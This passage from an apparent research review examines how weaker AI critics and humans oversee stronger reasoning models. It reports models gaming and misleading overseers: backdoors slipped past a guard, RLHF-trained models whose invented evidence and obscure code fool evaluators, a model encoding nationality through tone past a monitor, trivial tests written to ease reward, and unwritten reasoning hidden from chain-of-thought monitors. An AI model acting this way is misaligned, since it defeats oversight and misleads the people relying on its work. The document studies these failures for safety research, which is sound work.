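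In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked; the working ones were no more likely to get past the Guard. In the tests of fixed critics, by contrast, stronger policies' errors were harder to catch. The difference may be because the backdoors were deliberate and fairly simple, whereas a strong policy's ordinary errors are those it failed to detect itself.

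Engels and colleagues then calculated whether it helps to close a large gap in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Take a gap of 400 points in general ability, and suppose that each point adds one point of skill in either role:

| Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini | One stage of 400 points | Two stages of 200 points |
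|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 24% × 24% = 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 76% × 76% = 58% |

Stages help only if the task favours the Guard, much as a weaker critic is most useful where checking is easier than solving.

Engels and colleagues used their measured slopes and the best number of stages for each game to estimate success across a 400-point gap at 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The Wargames figure is close to the plain Elo formula's 9% only by coincidence, because the 400 points here are general ability, which translates into skill at a different rate in each game. All four figures are extrapolations from single games, as the researchers did not run a nested procedure.

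Step checking resembles these games in that a weaker model has to judge what a stronger one produces, and the task can matter as much as the gap in ability. But the Houdinis had instructions to deceive. A reasoning policy is often right and usually isn't trying to mislead anyone, so the weaker model's 9% chance of winning doesn't mean 91% of the steps a critic accepts are wrong. The models in the games also stayed fixed, while a policy in training adapts to its critic.

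A single rating also can't capture the Guard's blind spots, because it implies the same chance of winning for every kind of error.

### What experts found in research-level proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from current research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published the first ten questions in February 2026 and kept the answers secret for a short time. They later released comments on how models had failed. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) sorted these failures into four kinds:

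- inventing a citation
- presenting a false or unproved claim as a known result
- solving an easier problem than the one set
- getting each local step right without checking that the steps fit together.

False premises are hard for step-level critics to catch. One question asked whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent. The model's answer began with the claim that one of them is equivalent to a simpler measure, which it described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". This claim is false in three dimensions. The later steps followed correctly from it, so a critic that only checked whether each step follows from the ones before it could have caught the error only at that first claim, and only with knowledge of the field.

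A proof whose steps don't fit together may not contain a wrong step. In one geometry problem, the model correctly smoothed a surface near each corner but never showed that the separate adjustments were compatible. A critic could approve every sentence of such a proof, because the fault is an omission.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof had tested. All eight were wrong, and each left at least one important claim unjustified. An automatic detector searched for phrases such as "well-known" and used a language model to judge whether the claim needed support. It flagged four proofs. The other four had no such phrase at the unjustified claim, and some applied a real theorem in a setting where its conditions fail. Eight proofs are too few to show how common each failure is, but the missed cases resemble those that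 Juneja and colleagues' critic missed.

For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts refereed 39 solutions by four AI systems. They often found that a solution treated routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried over the hardest steps. Some solutions cited papers for results that the papers don't contain. One proof in probability theory relied on a false lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work. The referees constructed a counterexample, and all three recommended rejection. Solutions written this way give a step-level critic many easy steps to approve and very little text to check where an error is most likely.

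Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, measured how many of these errors an AI critic could find. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, which contained 24 errors. The critic, GPT-5.5, was closely related to the model that produced most of the proofs. It found 54% of the errors when it read each proof as a whole, and repeated readings barely helped.

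The critic did better when it first rewrote the proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checked them one at a time. It found 66% of the errors in one run and 71% over several. In one olympiad proof, for example, an early result established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but a later lemma used it as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The critic detected the discrepancy when the two statements were next to each other in a short module.

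Even the better method missed more than a quarter of the errors. The errors in the test were probably the clearer ones, since the researchers left out proofs on which the referees disagreed. The referees' reports also set the standard, so an error that every referee missed wasn't counted. On the competition proofs of Hard2Verify, a smaller critic found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs.

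First Proof (2026) reported a third round in October. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Wrong proofs now received negative marks, while blank answers received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the work of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the problems. Three of its five submissions were correct, a slightly lower share than GPT-6 Astra achieved on all ten, so the answers it submitted weren't especially trustworthy even though it had declined half the problems.

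The referees had an advantage that reviewers of new results lack, because every problem in the third round had a human solution of at most 12 pages that another mathematician had already checked. First Proof therefore shows what experts can catch when they are about as capable as the policy on the problem. Their success rate could be much lower on longer arguments without a known solution.

### Training on human approval

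People can also become worse critics of a model as it trains. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people would approve of. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the first according to a model of human judgments. They rewarded the second according to the two simplest tests of each program, because pilot evaluators had mostly relied on simple tests.

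People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and didn't know which version had written it. Training barely improved correctness, but people accepted many more wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
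| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. People didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Training changed the model's errors. Before training, an answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read and better at passing the kinds of tests people write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

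These models were less capable than the people judging them, who could probably have caught many more errors with more time. The study therefore shows what happens when reviewers lack time, and the results may or may not apply to reviewers who lack ability. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong, which also suggests that the problem came from the reward and not from training in general.

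Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting programs from a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the programs in their own study. This is also a reason for caution about Engels and colleagues' games, because a method that catches instructed deception may fail on errors that training unintentionally made persuasive.

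### Hidden reasoning and machine-checked proofs

A critic can judge only the steps a policy writes down. Recent models can solve harder mathematics problems without writing out any working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models, the starting points for reinforcement learning, can do more of this unwritten reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning this way, the written steps show a critic less of it.

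In mathematics, an alternative is to have the policy write proofs that a simple program can check, which doesn't require a critic as capable as the policy. Several major results of 2026 came with such proofs, including Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP. In October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. For the rest, readers had to depend on ordinary review. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and had to repair 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

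Someone still has to confirm that a Lean file states the intended theorem. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers evaluated four Lean submissions for one conjecture. One was a complete proof, one proved only part of the result, and two did not state the right theorem. But comparing the Lean statement with the intended theorem is much less work than checking a long proof, and a person who could never have found the proof may still be able to do the comparison.

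The share of mathematics that formal proof checking covers is changing quickly. In May, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that translating a research proof into a formal language could take experts months or years, even with AI assistance, partly because the libraries of formal definitions are incomplete. OpenAI's release five months later included well over a hundred complete formal proofs. Most other reasoning has no such check, because a diagnosis, a legal argument or an economic forecast depends on evidence and judgement that nobody knows how to state in a formal language such as Lean.

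### Rewarding only what an overseer endorses

Lightman and colleagues argued that step-level supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. Outcome supervision rewards whatever leads to the right result, including methods no one would approve of. But step-level rewards alone don't guarantee this benefit, because reinforcement learning usually credits a step with later rewards too. A policy can therefore learn to take a step that earns little by itself but sets up an exploit.

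Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step receives credit only for its own reward, which has two parts:

credit for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The policy can therefore learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. In the nine-step solution from *Stop Summation*, the fourth step would receive the critic's own score of 0.90 instead of the −0.17 it received when its credit included later errors.

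In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it hadn't seen.

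In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. A model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, although its monitor was no better.

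This protection has costs:

- **The policy gives up good ideas that the overseer can't appreciate.** Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant.
- **The approval can't depend on what happens next.** When the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, the model again learned to convey nationality. This rules out critics trained on whether sampled completions succeed, which includes many process reward models.
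- **Steps must be small enough to judge.** MONA does nothing about an exploit that fits into a single step, such as a program that simply stores the expected answers.

Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose exploits people can no longer detect. They don't recommend it for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct.

MONA probably offers less protection for written arguments than for plans of action, because a policy can assert a false premise in one step. Even under MONA, a policy might also learn to spread a doubtful inference over many small steps.

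The opposing view is that a critic's approval stops meaning much once the work is beyond its competence. The measures from earlier sections make this precise. When a critic approves a step, the odds that the step is right change by

odds after approval = odds before × (true positive rate / miss rate).

Zhou and colleagues' critic, Qwen2.5-72B, missed 32% of a weaker policy's errors and 83% of a stronger one's. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 3.1 for the weaker policy and by only 1.2 for the stronger one. The approval looks the same in both cases, but it is very weak evidence that the stronger policy's solution is correct.

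The two views differ mainly over what a critic does with a step it can't follow. If it rejects such steps, its approval remains informative, but the policy loses some good methods, a tradeoff MONA accepts. If it approves them, the policy learns to write steps the critic can't follow. The evidence so far favours the pessimistic view. Many critics accept most steps by default, and Wen and colleagues' human evaluators were more likely to be fully confident in a wrong answer after the model was trained, so people don't reliably notice when they can't judge an answer either. A critic that rejects whatever it can't verify might avoid this problem, but it would need training or instructions to do so, and the policy would have to write steps it can verify.

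### Filtering, rewarding and certifying

How accurate a critic needs to be depends on how it is used. A miss rate that is acceptable when the critic only filters outputs can ruin training when its scores are used as the reward.

| Use | What the critic has to do | What happens to an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs | Accept right solutions more often than wrong ones | It remains among the accepted solutions |
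| Supplying reward | Avoid overrating any wrong solution the policy could learn to write | It may become the policy's normal behaviour |
| Certifying correctness | Almost never accept a wrong solution, with evidence that this is so | Someone relies on it as true |

Filtering requires the least from the critic because the policy doesn't learn from the verdicts. Developers can also make a filter stricter, though it will then discard more good work. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a model writes 128 proofs for a problem and checks each one 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks produce a usable verdict and all of those verdicts are favourable.

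Suppose a proof must pass exactly 60 independent checks. A flaw that each check catches 5% of the time gets through in 5% of cases. A correct proof that each check wrongly rejects 1% of the time passes in only 55% of cases, which is acceptable if the model can write more proofs. A flaw the model can never detect always passes. If no proof passes after eight rounds of revision, the system submits its highest-ranked one anyway, so its output comes with no guarantee.

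An average miss rate is a poor guide to how well a critic's reward will hold up in training, because the policy can learn to make the errors that the critic misses most. The critic needs to be most accurate on hard problems. In the simplest case of Moya and colleagues' model, a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will learn the wrong solution if the critic misses more than about 1% of the policy's errors. Yet the critic is also most likely to be unreliable on problems that the policy rarely solves.

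Using a critic as a reward also makes it less useful as a filter. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist an antibiotic. During training, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the critic accepts, so its approval becomes weaker evidence that a step is correct. Developers who need a final filter should therefore keep a second critic out of training, preferably one with different weaknesses.

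To certify a policy's solutions, a critic must rarely miss that policy's errors, and there must be a way to show this. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted solutions are wrong, an independent checker would have to examine about 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. When no checker matches the policy, nobody can do that examination reliably. Agreement among weaker critics, or among repeated checks by one model as in DeepSeekMath-V2's labelling process, is not a substitute for it.

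Formal proof avoids this difficulty where it is available. Prover–estimator debate aims to provide a guarantee for arguments that can't be formalised, but only for those that still hold despite a few small errors. Without either, a critic's approval can help someone decide which of a strong policy's arguments to read first, but it can't show that an argument is right.
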